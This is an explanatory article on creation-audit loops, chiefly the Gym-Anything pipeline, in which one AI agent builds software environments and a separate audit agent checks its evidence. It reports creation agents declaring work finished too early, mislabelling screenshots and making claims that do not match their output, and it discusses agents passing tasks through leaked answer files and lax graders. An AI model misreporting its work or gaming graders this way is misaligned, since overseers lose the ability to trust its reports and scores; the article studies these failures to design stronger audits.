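# Creation-audit loops: using a separate auditing agent to decide whether an agent-built environment is accepted

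## Agent environments, graders and the case for a separate check

In a creation-audit loop, one AI agent builds something, usually a software environment for training or testing other agents, and a second agent checks evidence about the result against a written checklist before anyone uses it. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, or operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) named the pattern in *Gym-Anything* and used it to turn 200 software applications into environments. How much the second agent can know about an environment depends on who produced the evidence and what the checklist covers.

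### What an environment contains

An environment is software in a defined starting state, with a way for an agent to act on it. For a desktop program, this includes the operating system, the program itself, its data files and any background processes. A task adds an instruction and a way to score the attempt. Aggarwal and colleagues write a task as a triple (E, p, V), where E is the environment in a start state s₀, p is an instruction in ordinary language, and V is a function that maps the record of the attempt to a score. Each attempt begins with a reset to s₀. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen capture, and takes an action, such as a click. When the agent stops or reaches a step limit, V scores the attempt. The program or model that computes V is the grader. Many papers call it a verifier, but others use that word for an agent that checks someone else's work,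 so "grader" is less ambiguous.

In an invented task for a spreadsheet program, the file expenses.xlsx holds a year of expense claims. The instruction is to add up the travel claims for March and put the total in cell B2 of a sheet named Summary. The grader opens the saved file and compares B2 with the correct total, 4,310.

Suppose the setup script fails to copy expenses.xlsx into place. Every honest attempt to add up the expenses then scores zero, so strong and weak agents get the same score and the task provides no useful training signal. If the grader is also lax, an agent that makes up a file and a total may earn a reward.

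Suppose instead that the file is there, but the builder has also left expected_total.txt in the same folder. An agent that opens it can pass without reading any claims. The score then reflects the agent's willingness to look around the folder, and training on such passes strengthens the habit of searching for answer files.

The grader can be too lenient or too strict. If it accepts any number in B2, wrong totals pass. If it compares B2 as text, it may reject 4,310.00 and penalise an agent that did the work correctly.

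An average score can hide these defects. For example, a benchmark might have 100 such tasks, ten with missing files and ten with leaked answers. An agent that would solve 60% of the tasks if all were sound solves 48 of the 80 sound tasks, none of the ten with missing files and, if it opens the answer files, all ten with leaked answers. Its score is 58, close to the 60 it would get if every task were sound. Under the same conditions, an agent that would solve 90% scores 82 and one that would solve 20% scores 26, so the defects also shrink the gap between strong and weak agents, in this case from 70 points to 56.

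Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to evaluate and operate such agents, gives conditions under which a passing score supports a claim about capability. The benchmark must match the work in question, the solution must not depend on exposure to the answer before or during the task, and the grader must reject incorrect work. The leaked answer violates the second condition and the lax grader violates the third. The missing file is a different problem because it makes failures, rather than passes, uninformative.

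When a grader is used in training, its errors can affect how the model behaves on later tasks. One method trains a smaller model to imitate only the attempts that the grader passed, as Aggarwal and colleagues did with roughly 2,000 attempts, so the model also learns to imitate any attempts that the grader passed by mistake.

### Why agents now build environments

Building an environment by hand often takes weeks of expert effort per application, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. Installing the program is only part of the work, because a realistic environment also needs realistic data, such as annotated CT scans for a radiology viewer or transaction histories and vendor accounts for a company's accounting system. Earlier teams mostly set up a virtual machine by hand and saved a snapshot of it. Snapshots are hard to inspect or reuse in part, and any change means repeating the manual setup.

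Scripts remove much of that difficulty. One script installs the software, another configures it and loads data, and a third prepares the start state for a particular task. For LibreOffice Calc, the install script can be a single command, and the configuration script only needs to download a sample spreadsheet. The job then consists of writing scripts, starting the program and looking at the screen, which a coding agent can attempt.

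The agent that builds the environment also reports on it, which raises the question of whether to trust its report. A claim is anything the creation agent says about its own work, including comments in the code, file names and the closing summary. Evidence is a record that can contradict a claim, such as a screenshot, a log, a database query or a test run. A log counts as evidence if a program wrote it while running, but if the agent typed it out itself, it is another claim. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but an external test counted only 44% of its attempts as solved. Although a submission is not quite a claim that the work is correct, treating it as one would have been wrong for most of that model's attempts.

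The remedy that takes the least extra work is a self-check, in which the agent that built the environment verifies its own work in the same context, meaning the running record of instructions, messages and tool output. In a creation-audit loop, an audit agent makes the judgement instead. It runs separately, has its own instructions and applies a set of written criteria called the audit checklist. An acceptance gate is a rule that blocks the environment from use until stated conditions hold.

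### The general loop

Designs vary, but most follow this order:

1. **Build.** The creation agent receives a target, such as a named program, and writes the setup scripts, the data and sometimes the tasks and graders.
2. **Produce evidence.** It starts the environment and saves screenshots, logs and query results.
3. **Audit.** The audit agent compares the evidence with the checklist and writes down what is wrong. In some designs it also reads the scripts or runs the environment itself.
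4. **Repair.** The creation agent receives the findings, changes the environment and collects new evidence.
5. **Audit again.** One audit and the repairs that follow it make up an audit round. The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds or until no serious finding remains.
6. **Accept or reject.** The environment passes the gate, or it goes back, or someone discards it.

Step 5 is easy to skip, but skipping it can mean relying on a verdict that no longer applies. For example, a repair that moves expenses.xlsx to a new folder can leave the grader checking the old one. Jarmak recommends treating each repaired candidate as a new item with its own identity, so that nobody changes an artifact that already has a verdict.

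Step 6 can also be present without having any effect. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where work can proceed despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where the decision is tied to a mechanism that enforces it. A loop that releases the environment after three rounds, whatever the last audit found, has only an advisory review.

The auditor in step 3 can detect some faults in the expenses task but not others. A checklist item might read "the data file is present and opens in the program". A screenshot with the March rows in view supports it, and a screenshot of a "file not found" message refutes it, whatever the creation agent wrote in its summary. The screenshots don't reveal the leaked answer, because expected_total.txt is in a folder that none of them shows. They don't test the grader either. Someone has to put a wrong number in B2 and run the grader to find out whether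 it accepts any number.

### Separating the maker from the checker

Early research on language models had models check their own work. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model wrote an answer, gave itself feedback and revised the answer, repeating the cycle until it met a stopping condition. The method used three prompts and no training, and its examples included making a chat reply more engaging and a piece of code more efficient. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) summarises later findings that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that models acting as judges favour their own output. These results suggest that rereading one's own work adds less than observing something new. They do not settle how well a current agent can check an environment it has built, because the agent can run a program and read the error message, which is a form of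 external feedback.

Software engineers had faced the same question about human developers decades earlier, and for critical systems they answered it with independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* describes verification as checking whether a team is building the product right, that is, to its requirements, and validation as checking whether it is building the right product. For the expenses task, verification would compare the environment with its description, and validation would check whether adding up March travel claims is a sensible test of office work. The main standard for these processes, IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025), sets different requirements for different integrity levels.

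The "independent" part is less obvious than it sounds. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) counted as IV&V everyone involved in verification and validation except the developers themselves. The National Academies committee called independence the most misunderstood characteristic of the practice and described it as freedom to operate without interference or restraint. NASA follows the IEEE in dividing it into three parts:

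- Technical independence: the reviewers use their own expertise to assess the product, apart from the developer.
- Managerial independence: a separate organisation is responsible for the review, and it chooses what to examine, how and when.
- Financial independence: the developer's organisation does not control the budget.

NASA reports that issues on the Shuttle and the International Space Station still emerged well into operations, even though its best engineers were involved, and that new tools and perspectives exposed more of them. This experience comes from a programme that performs such reviews and is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that expertise alone does not catch every problem.

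Aviation standards require more independent checking of software when a malfunction would be more dangerous. Authorities approve airborne software largely under DO-178C, which sorts software into levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, which has no objectives. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that one of the main differences between Levels C and B is that Level B requires developers to show more things "with independence", including that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code complies with its low-level requirements. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), a paper from a joint EUROCAE/RTCA user group, explains that one such requirement, for software tools at the two strictest qualification levels,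 means that the person who wrote the validation cases should not be the person who developed the tool. The paper is informational and has no regulatory force, but its rule would exclude a creation agent that picks its own tests and then presents the results as proof.

Two of the weaknesses that Holloway and Graydon found in the aviation argument carry over to audits of environments. First, the aviation process relies on requirements set outside it, so if those are bad, following the guidance may well produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. Similarly, if an audit checklist has no item on leaked answers, a diligent auditor would confirm every item and pass an environment that contains the answer file. Second, the process relies on the integrity of the records used as evidence, and DO-178C does not consistently make clear how a developer must demonstrate that integrity. In an environment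 audit, those records are often the creation agent's own screenshots and logs.

Sion and April adapt the IEEE's three parts of independence to AI agents. Technical independence means that the checker does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or artifacts, and may be a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own control loop does not start, configure or stop the checker. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, because a checker rewarded when the build passes has the same incentive as the builder. They also keep the checker from making repairs, since that would make it a second builder.

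Their strictest rule concerns what the builder may see. Once passing a set of visible tests ends the job, those tests act as a reward, and many incorrect programs can earn it. Sion and April define the resulting "evaluation gap" as

Δ = Pr[the program passes the visible tests] − Pr[the program passes hidden tests of the same specification].

In a hypothetical case where 95% of programs pass the visible tests and 70% pass the hidden ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. The proposed remedy is to withhold the checker's tests and return only reproducible counterexamples. A creation agent that has read the audit checklist is in much the same position as a builder with visible tests. But withholding the checklist has a drawback, because the creation agent also uses it to learn what a good environment looks like.

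### The test oracle problem

A separate auditing agent still needs a correct answer to judge against. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. Test inputs are much easier to generate than judgements. A script can produce a thousand expense files in a minute, but each one needs a correct total before a grader can use it.

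Barr and colleagues describe the possible errors by comparing an oracle D with an ideal oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, G(a) ⇒ D(a). An audit agent that isn't sound accepts some defective environments (false acceptances), and one that isn't complete rejects some correct ones (false rejections). In general, no oracle is both sound and complete, and outside trivial cases nobody has G to compare it with.

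Some faults, such as a crash, are wrong in nearly any program, so recognising them takes very little knowledge. Barr and colleagues use the term implicit oracle for the detection of these obvious faults. This is why screenshots work well as evidence that software has started. To check whether a total such as 4,310 is right, however, the auditor needs a specification, a trusted earlier result or its own calculation.

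The problem is worse when one agent writes everything. Suppose the creation agent takes "travel claims for March" to mean claims that employees filed in March, but the person who commissioned the task meant claims for trips taken in March, which total 3,875. The agent writes the grader from its own reading, runs a trial solution based on the same reading and records a pass. The pass is genuine, and the grader and the solution agree, but the task is wrong because both rest on the same misreading. Sion and April describe the same problem in software generally, where code and tests that derive from one misinterpretation confirm each other.

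An audit agent that reads the grader's comments first is likely to adopt the same interpretation of the instruction. It has a chance of disagreeing if it works out the total from the instruction and the raw data before opening the grader. In Sion and April's framework, the checker likewise derives its tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the program. However, the checker may misread the specification too and reject correct work.

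Working separately also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which program versions that people had developed independently still failed in correlated ways. Two runs of the same language model also share training data, so a separate context may remove only part of the correlation.

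## How the Gym-Anything creation-audit loop works

Gym-Anything uses separate runs of one model family to build environments and to audit them. Aggarwal and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5/4.6, run through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for the creation agent, the audit agent and a third agent that condenses notes. They don't say which version did which job, so Opus 4.6 may sometimes have audited Opus 4.5's work. In principle both agents have the same tools and can open the same files. The auditor differs in having a new session and a different prompt, although Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a different model as auditor on ten applications.

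The loop starts from the name of an application. The Gym-Anything paper chose 200 applications by estimating how much US economic activity involves each one, and left out programs that need a paid licence, an online account or special hardware. The released tool takes whatever name the user types in.

### Scripts and configuration

The creation agent has to turn the name into three scripts (install, configure and task setup) and a configuration file, env.json. This file specifies the operating-system image, the memory and processor limits, the user accounts and when the library runs each script. In an example for Moodle, a platform for online courses, Aggarwal and colleagues attach install_moodle.sh to the pre_start hook and setup_moodle.sh to the post_start hook. The task-setup script runs later, from a pre_task hook, so all Moodle tasks can share the first two scripts.

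Another script, export_result.sh, runs after an attempt. It collects facts such as whether an output file exists, how large it is and when the agent saved it. It writes these in JSON, a structured text format that a grading program can read. For the expenses task, it could record the time of the last save and the value in cell B2.

The library saves a checkpoint after each setup stage, so a new task can start from a finished installation. This saves a lot of time but can hide a broken install script, because an environment restored from a checkpoint may still appear to work. The creation prompt includes an instruction to run a final test without the cache, which would expose the problem.

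### The creation prompt and the re-prompt

The creation agent's prompt is about 800 lines long and is the same for every application. The first three of its seven phases consist of reading. The agent studies the library's core files, then searches the web for how to install the target program, which services it needs, how it stores data and whether it opens with a first-run wizard. It also reads notes from earlier runs and looks at similar existing environments.

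In phase four the agent plans what each script will do, and in phase five it writes the configuration file, the scripts and the task files, including a grading program. Under a rule marked as critical in this part of the prompt, the agent must use only real data from public datasets or official samples and may not make any up.

Phase six is interactive testing. The agent starts the virtual machine, takes a screenshot, works out what is on the screen, performs an action and takes another screenshot. It has to confirm that the application is visible and in the right state, that the real data is there and that an agent could complete the task. In phase seven, the agent runs the test without the cache, goes through the full checklist, saves the evidence and writes notes for later agents.

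Phases six and seven amount to a self-check, but Aggarwal and colleagues report that the agent often declares the job done too early. It uses placeholder data, leaves the software on the wrong screen or never runs the environment at all. They speculate that the cause is "context fatigue", in which the agent loses track of what remains to be done after hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

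Gym-Anything first tries to fix skipped steps without an auditor. When the agent stops, a standard message tells it to reread the guidelines and checklists and complete whatever it skipped. The released tool, *creation_audit*, sends this "blind nudge" (the documentation's term) once by default. The message is easy to send because nobody has to find out what is wrong with the environment first. Gym-Anything reports that it leads the agent to fix many omissions, but gives no count. It probably helps most when the agent has forgotten a step. If the agent misunderstood the step, rereading the same instructions in the same context may lead to the same mistake.

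### The evidence folder

The creation agent must save its evidence in a folder named evidence_docs inside the environment's directory. Aggarwal and colleagues require three kinds:

- Screenshots with timestamps, which show the application after startup, the start state of each task and the absence of error dialogs that would block work.
- A JSON file for each task, with the results of database queries, file checks and service checks, and with baseline counts such as the number of records before the attempt.
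- The output of the export script, to prove that it runs without error and produces all the expected fields.

The paper's worked example is a task in Android Studio, a program for writing Android apps. The solver must find and fix nine deliberate bugs in seven files of a study-planner app with a half-finished offline feature, then build the app. The evidence folder holds screenshots of the open project, a listing of more than 46 files, a fingerprint (MD5 hash) of each of the seven faulty files, and the log of a failed build. The failed build is evidence that the start state is correct, because the task begins with a broken app. An auditor who saw the log without the task description could easily mistake it for a defect. However, the failed build does not show that the app would compile with all nine bugs fixed.

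Programs wrote most of these records, but the creation agent decided which commands to run, when to take each screenshot and which files to keep.

### The two checklists

The paper contains two checklists for the audit agent but does not explain how they relate. The first has five criteria, and Aggarwal and colleagues write that each targets a failure they saw while developing the pipeline.

- Description quality: the instruction must give enough detail to complete the task, without explaining things the agent should know, such as which features of the program to use. It must not allow two correct approaches when only one would earn credit.
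- Start state: the first screenshot must show the right program on the right screen with the right data, and there must be enough evidence that the task is feasible.
- Data authenticity: the data must be real, must match the description and must be challenging enough. A few rows in a spreadsheet would not do.
- Comments: the auditor must ignore every comment in the code, scripts and configuration files.
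- Evidence verification: the auditor must use the evidence folder to decide whether the creation agent finished its work, prefer screenshots to verbal claims and object strongly to misleading proof.

Under an additional note, the auditor should treat the lack of a suitable screenshot of the start state as by far the most severe issue. The start-state criterion requires only a proper start state with reasonable data, not a demonstration of the whole task being completed. This is weaker than the requirement in the paper's appendix on evidence that the creation agent show each task is solvable.

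The second checklist has 11 technical checks. The last column gives the matching evidence from the Android Studio example.

| No. | Check | Requirement | Android Studio evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software running | The application is visible in the correct start state | Screenshots of the open project |
| 2 | Data files valid | All project and data files exist and are not empty | File listing with sizes |
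| 3 | Permissions | The agent's user account can write to the output folders | Write test |
| 4 | Stale outputs | No result files remain from earlier runs | Check that the old result file is absent |
| 5 | Timestamp | A file records when the task started | Recorded start time |
| 6 | Data elements | Everything the task presupposes is there | Files confirming all nine bugs |
| 7 | Operations | The main tools run | Log of the failing build |
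| 8 | Export script | The script produces valid JSON | Saved output of the script |
| 9 | File writing | The agent can write to project files and the temporary folder | Write test |
| 10 | Network | Outside connections work, if the task needs them | Successful ping |
| 11 | Interface | The window manager reports an open application window | List of open windows |

Checks 4 and 5 help prevent an agent that did nothing from earning credit for a result file left over from an earlier run. A recorded start time lets a grader check that the file was created or changed after the attempt began.

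Most of the technical checks are yes-or-no questions that a short command can answer. The five criteria need more judgement, for example about whether an instruction gives away too much. Neither list includes testing whether the grader would pass a wrong answer. Check 8 only establishes that the grader will receive something it can read. According to one published audit, its instructions allow placeholder graders. This makes sense because a later stage produces a separate scoring checklist for each task, which a vision-language model (one that can read images as well as text) applies to screenshots of the attempt. The audit therefore does not check an environment's final grader.

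It is also unclear who applied the technical checks. The worked example, a completed table for Android Studio, has 12 rows because it counts a working export and valid JSON separately, and every row is marked "PASS". For CUA-World-Long, a set of 200 especially long tasks, the system that built each task runs the same 12 checks itself on a live environment. The Android Studio table is part of what the paper calls the evidence log. If the creation agent filled it in, each "PASS" is that agent's own claim, and the evidence for it is in the files named in the same row.

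### Why the auditor ignores comments

The audit prompt says that the creation agent "is likely misleading you" and repeats the order not to believe any comments. The creation agent can mislead the auditor without being dishonest. Aggarwal and colleagues mostly describe an agent that forgets steps and then reports them as done, and they call some of its statements "self-misleading". The auditor can't tell a lie from a mistake, and the environment is equally broken either way.

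The creation agent writes comments such as "real data loaded" itself, often before it has run anything, so they would read the same if the data had failed to load. A screenshot of the running program would show the error or the empty window.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 70% of environments have their data loaded, and that the comment "real data loaded" appears in 95% of those and in 90% of the others. After reading the comment, the auditor should put the probability that the data is there at

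(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.71,

which is barely higher than before. Suppose that a screenshot with the records in view exists for 95% of the environments with data but for only 5% of the others, perhaps because a few agents reuse an old image. Seeing that screenshot raises the probability to about 98%. If it is missing, the probability falls to about 11%.

The 5% depends on the auditor looking closely at the image, because a screenshot's file name and caption can be wrong. In one published audit, the image labelled as a task's start state showed a different screen. Some facts never appear on a screen. A table of patients looks much the same whether the names came from a public dataset or from the creation agent. To find out, the auditor has to read the script, where a download command or a typed-in list of names shows the source of the data even if the comment above it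 is wrong.

An auditor that ignores comments can miss true and useful information. For example, a comment might explain that a script waits two minutes because a database starts slowly, and an auditor that disregards it may report the wait as a fault. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how many audit findings were wrong.

### Audit rounds and repairs

The audit agent writes a report and leaves the repairs to the creation agent, as Sion and April recommend.

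The released tool runs two audit rounds by default. A standard run consists of the build, the re-prompt, an audit, repairs, a second audit and more repairs. According to Gym-Anything, this takes between 30 minutes and several hours per environment, depending on the software, and each environment needs 10 to 40 GB of disk and memory headroom for its virtual machine. Users can ask for more rounds, and the documentation's example for difficult software uses four rounds for Bahmni, a hospital records system. They can also replace Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Each audit starts in a fresh context without the creation agent's written-out reasoning (its chain of thought).

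On this description, nobody audits the last repairs. The creation agent changes the environment again after the second audit, so the final audit report may not match the finished environment. Jarmak's recommendation on repaired candidates would require another audit here. Adding rounds would not help, because each round ends with repairs. The tool would have to finish with an audit or stop as soon as the auditor requests no changes.

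The tool also seems to keep only the latest report, since the documentation gives one file name per environment and describes the file as the final audit. The paper describes the reports from both rounds as "recovered" for three environments, and in all three the second audit confirmed the repair. These cases show that the feedback can work, but not how often it does, because they were chosen as illustrations. The paper's experiments on the pipeline don't include a run without audits or a comparison of different numbers of rounds, so they don't measure how much the second round adds.

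### The shared memory

The creation agent carries what it learns from one environment to the next in a folder of text files. At the start, the folder contains the handwritten creation prompt, including its checklists. After each environment, the agent records what it tried, what failed and what fixed it, dividing the record between notes on that program and general notes. Gym-Anything's *Extras*, the documentation for the project's additional tools, shows the same two sets of notes in the released version, where the tool reads and adds to them as it runs. Agents working in parallel share the folder, so one can use a fix that another has just found.

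In Aggarwal and colleagues' example, one agent found that a web platform with several services needed a script that kept checking the services until they were ready and then opened the interface. After the agent recorded this, later agents included this check by default for web platforms.

The notes on individual programs eventually become too long, and agents miss details in them. After every L environments, a summarising agent therefore reads all the files and moves common patterns into the general notes. Gym-Anything estimates that this adds about 1/L of the cost of having every agent read everything. With L = 20, that would be about 5%. The paper expects the time per environment to fall as notes accumulate, but it does not test the pipeline without the memory.

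The paper describes no audit of the memory. Correct notes save time in every later environment, but a wrong one could introduce the same fault into many of them. Auditors who look at one environment at a time might not notice the pattern. The memory also includes the checklists, so the creation agent knows much of what an auditor will look for, like a builder that can see the tests its work must pass.

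### Whether the auditor runs the environment

The paper gives two accounts of whether the auditor runs the environment. In the main text, Aggarwal and colleagues write that it studies the screenshots and logs, inspects the scripts and configuration files and, "if necessary", runs the environment. In Appendix D, they write that it reviews the evidence without re-running the environment, and that the JSON records let it confirm the starting conditions without launching the virtual machine. The released tool's documentation likewise has the auditor review the evidence folder.

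One published audit suggests that auditors did not always use the option to run the software. In the first round for SeisComP, an earthquake-monitoring program, the evidence folder was empty. The auditor read the setup scripts, thought them well structured and said it could not confirm that the environment worked, though it could have checked by starting it. Gym-Anything reports that the environment did work and that the creation agent had merely skipped the evidence.

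Most likely, the auditor had permission to run environments but often worked from files. If so, it could detect that a screenshot was missing or that a log contradicted a description. It would be much less likely to detect a fault that the creation agent never captured in a screenshot or log, such as a menu that crashes when opened.

### Whether a failed audit blocks an environment

Gym-Anything states in Appendix D that every item on the technical checklist must pass before an environment is accepted. Yet two of the published audits end with the verdict "pass with moderate issues", and one of these lists two high-severity problems. The rule may apply only to the 11 technical checks, while the published audits follow the five criteria. But both lists require a correct start state, and one of the two audits marks a start-state screenshot as a failure and still passes the environment overall.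 In that case, the screenshot was wrong, but the setup script did open the right page.

Alternatively, the rule may describe the finished environment, and the verdict may describe an earlier stage. Gym-Anything reports that both audits led to fixes before the environments were included, which supports this reading, but no later audit of either environment has been published. The five criteria include no threshold for the number or severity of problems an environment may have and still pass.

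The sources also differ on when the loop ends. On the project page, Aggarwal and colleagues write that the audits continue until the environment is "production-ready". In the paper, the loop runs for a set number of iterations, and the released tool stops after two rounds unless the user chooses another number.

The tool writes the new environment into the benchmark's folder and the audit report into another. Its documentation doesn't mention any step that uses the auditor's verdict to hold back a failed environment. The user is then supposed to run a command called "verify spec", start the environment, look at the desktop, and consult the last audit if something is wrong. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the command checks the specifications of the environment and its tasks, so an environment full of invented data could pass if its files follow the required format. The source code may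 contain an undocumented check. As documented, the audit is what Jarmak would call an advisory review, and the person who ran the tool decides whether to use the environment.

### The resulting environments

The project produced environments for 200 applications on Linux, Windows and Android, from image editors to business systems made up of several services. Aggarwal and colleagues then confirmed by hand that every environment launches and that each of the 200 tasks in CUA-World-Long loads with the right start state and data. They did not solve all the tasks, and they say they cannot guarantee that every one is solvable.

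Most of the collection's 12,103 tasks came from a later stage; the published audits cover only two to five tasks per application. For each application, an agent based on Claude Opus first wrote about five tasks and tried them in the running software. Gemini 3 Pro, a cheaper model, then used these as examples to write about 75 more without running anything. To filter the results, Gym-Anything launched each task and had another model compare a single screenshot of its start state with the instruction. In a test on ten applications, 88.9% of the tasks written from examples passed this comparison, against 55.2% of those written without examples.

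This filter covers part of the start-state criterion. It does not check whether the data is real or whether the instruction reveals the answer, and the paper does not describe the audit agent reviewing these additional tasks.

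## What Gym-Anything's audits caught and what they left unchecked

Aggarwal and colleagues publish findings from five audits in some detail. For Odoo (customer and sales records) and Wireshark (network traffic), they print one abridged report each. For PEBL (psychology experiments), SeisComP (earthquake monitoring) and Graphite (charts of measurements over time), they print excerpts from both audit rounds, which show the fault and then the repair. They chose all five as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such findings are.

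| Environment | Claim | Evidence against the claim | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odoo | A screenshot shows the sales board at the start of a task | The image shows an empty form | Start state | Pass with moderate issues |
| Wireshark | The number in the instruction is only a format example | The data file gives exactly that number as the answer | Description quality | Pass with moderate issues |
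| PEBL | The arrow keys answer each trial | The experiment's own screen names the shift keys | Description quality | Fail, then pass |
| SeisComP | The environment is finished | The evidence folder is empty | Evidence verification | Fail, then pass |
| Graphite | The task is of medium difficulty | The instruction lists every click | Description quality | Fail, then pass |

### Contradictions in the files

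Odoo displays sales leads (possible customers) as cards on a board. The first of the environment's five tasks starts from this board and asks the agent to create a lead. The creation agent wrote in its notes that create_lead_start_state.png shows the board, but the auditor opened the image and found a blank form, which appears only after someone clicks "New". The creation agent also described crm_pipeline_final.png as the board after all five tasks, but it shows the same blank form. The auditor suggested that the creation agent had either saved one image under two names or taken both while the program was in the same wrong state.

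The setup script opens the right page, and a third image does show the board. So the task probably started correctly, and only its documentation was wrong.

The PEBL task's instruction named the wrong keys, a fault that would have affected every attempt. The task was to run a flanker experiment, in which a participant reports the direction of the arrow in the centre of the screen. The instruction told the solver to press the left or right arrow key, but a screenshot in the creation agent's own evidence folder shows an on-screen prompt for the left or right shift key, and the experiment ignores the arrow keys. A solver could complete a trial only by disregarding the instruction and reading the screen. The creation agent rewrote the instruction to say that the solver should use the keys named on the screen, and the second audit passed it.

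In one of the Wireshark tasks, an agent must count the DNS queries (requests to look up an internet address) in a file of recorded traffic and save the count as a plain integer. The instructions give "19" as an example of the format. The file contains 19 queries and 19 responses, so an agent can pass by copying the example without opening the file.

The checklist has no item on leaked answers. The auditor recorded the leak under description quality, as excess detail. In the same entry, it called the leak both a "minor concern" and a "significant issue" before settling on "moderate". An auditor can evidently use a related item to report a fault the checklist omits, but one success does not show that auditors do this reliably.

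The auditor's severity ratings did not match how much each problem affected scores. The leaked answer lets anyone pass the DNS task, but the auditor rated it only moderate. It rated both of Odoo's wrong labels high, though they probably changed no scores. The audit prompt partly explains this, because it ranks a missing screenshot of the start state above every other fault. A gate that blocked only high-severity problems would have rejected Odoo and accepted the DNS task with its leaked answer.

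Checklists work well for contradictions like these because both halves are in the files, and an auditor needs no expertise in sales or psychology to see that a form is not a board or that a shift key is not an arrow key. A second auditor can confirm the finding, and later check the repair, by opening the same two files.

An auditor working from the folder can catch a false claim only if the creation agent saved evidence that contradicts it. If the agent had saved screenshots of only PEBL's opening menu, the auditor would have had nothing to compare with the arrow keys mentioned in the instruction.

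### Missing evidence

The SeisComP environment's two tasks use real data on the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that struck Japan's Noto Peninsula in 2024. In the first round, the evidence folder was empty, and the auditor listed what it could not confirm: whether the two programs launched, whether the station and earthquake data had downloaded, whether the data had reached the database, and whether either task could start.

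By the second round, the folder contained screenshots showing five Indonesian monitoring stations in one program and the Noto earthquake in the other. The auditor also reported that the earthquake's details matched the US Geological Survey's catalogue. This is a stronger check than comparing two of the creation agent's own files, because the creation agent doesn't control the catalogue. The excerpt gives the event's catalogue number but doesn't describe how the auditor made the comparison.

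An empty folder is the easiest fault to detect, since a directory listing is enough. The software did work, so the auditor's first verdict failed a sound environment. The rule behind the verdict was still reasonable, because the auditor could not tell from the folder alone whether anyone had ever started the environment. The repair also took little work, and it made the creation agent launch both programs, which would have exposed a fault if there had been one.

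A check for the mere presence of screenshots would have passed Odoo, whose folder held plenty of images, including the two with wrong labels.

### Judgements of realism and difficulty

In the Graphite task, the solver has to chart a server's processor use, smoothed with a moving average. The original instruction listed which menu to open, which buttons to press and where to type the number 10. The auditor failed it because these step-by-step directions left the solver nothing to work out in a medium-difficulty task. The rewritten instruction specifies the measurement, the function and the window of 10, and the solver has to find the controls.

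Instructions that spell out the clicks were the most common finding across all environments. On the project page, Aggarwal and colleagues name six other applications where auditors flagged them, including the planetarium program Stellarium and the molecule viewer PyMOL, but don't say how many tasks were affected. The creation agent may include the clicks to make the instruction clear, since it has just worked them out during testing. The checklist partly encourages this, because the same criterion requires enough detail to complete the task and counts too much as a fault.

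Auditors did not apply this criterion evenly. A Wireshark task, also of medium difficulty, names the menu path, the button to press and an alternative way to copy the data. Its auditor rated the problem as moderate and passed the environment, whereas Graphite's auditor rated a similar walkthrough as high severity and failed the task. Graphite's new instruction still names the function to use, although the criterion gives "what features to use" as an example of excess detail. The auditor could defend this because the smoothed curve is the result the task asks for, but another auditor could just as easily object.

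The complaint about Wireshark's data combines a fact with a judgement. The five traffic files contain between 35 and 92 packets, the small units in which networks send data, and the tasks use only files of 35 to 60 packets. One task is to find which address sent the most data in a file with only two addresses, so a guess succeeds half the time. Any auditor can count packets and addresses, but deciding whether the data is "challenging enough" takes judgement, because the checklist requires this without setting a threshold. The Wireshark auditor wanted files with hundreds of conversations, but a small file may suit a task that is meant to be easy.

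The Odoo auditor was more lenient about data. It accepted invented company names, which the environment had added to Odoo's own demonstration records, as "synthetic but realistic", despite the rule that data must be real.

A finding that rests on judgement may also be easier to leave unrepaired. Aggarwal and colleagues say that the Odoo and Wireshark audits led to concrete fixes before the environments joined the collection, but they don't list the fixes. The auditor had complained about the size of the Wireshark file with 35 packets and described its contents as trivial traffic from netcat, a simple tool for sending data between machines. Unless someone replaced that file and kept its name, one of the sample tasks from the finished collection still uses it. The task casts the solver as an analyst investigating a possible port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open connections.

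### Graders

The Odoo report lists the graders under "no issues found" and cites the rule that allows placeholders. Under this rule, an auditor could pass an environment whose graders did no grading.

The Wireshark auditor rated each of its five graders acceptable or good. It noticed that one grader only searched the saved file for keywords. That grader's task requires the names of network protocols and their percentages, so a file with the right names and wrong percentages might pass. The auditor listed this as a minor issue. It did not report running any grader on a wrong answer, and the checklist does not require this.

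The exemption matters more for other users than for the paper's own scores, which come from a separate model. Each task folder includes code that checks whether the task was solved, according to the project's documentation, and the library runs that code when an attempt ends. Someone who trains an agent on these folders without setting up the separate scoring could be relying on code that no auditor had to examine. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that many of the grading programs may be broken, and in their comparison such programs agreed with human judges less than half the time.

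A later step checks the expected answers instead of the grading code. It has three phases:

1. A model reads the task's files, identifies the source of the data and lists every expected value, such as a measurement or a count.
2. A model with web search tries to confirm or correct each value.
3. A model marks the values as verified, contradicted or unverified, and passes only the verified ones to the scoring model.

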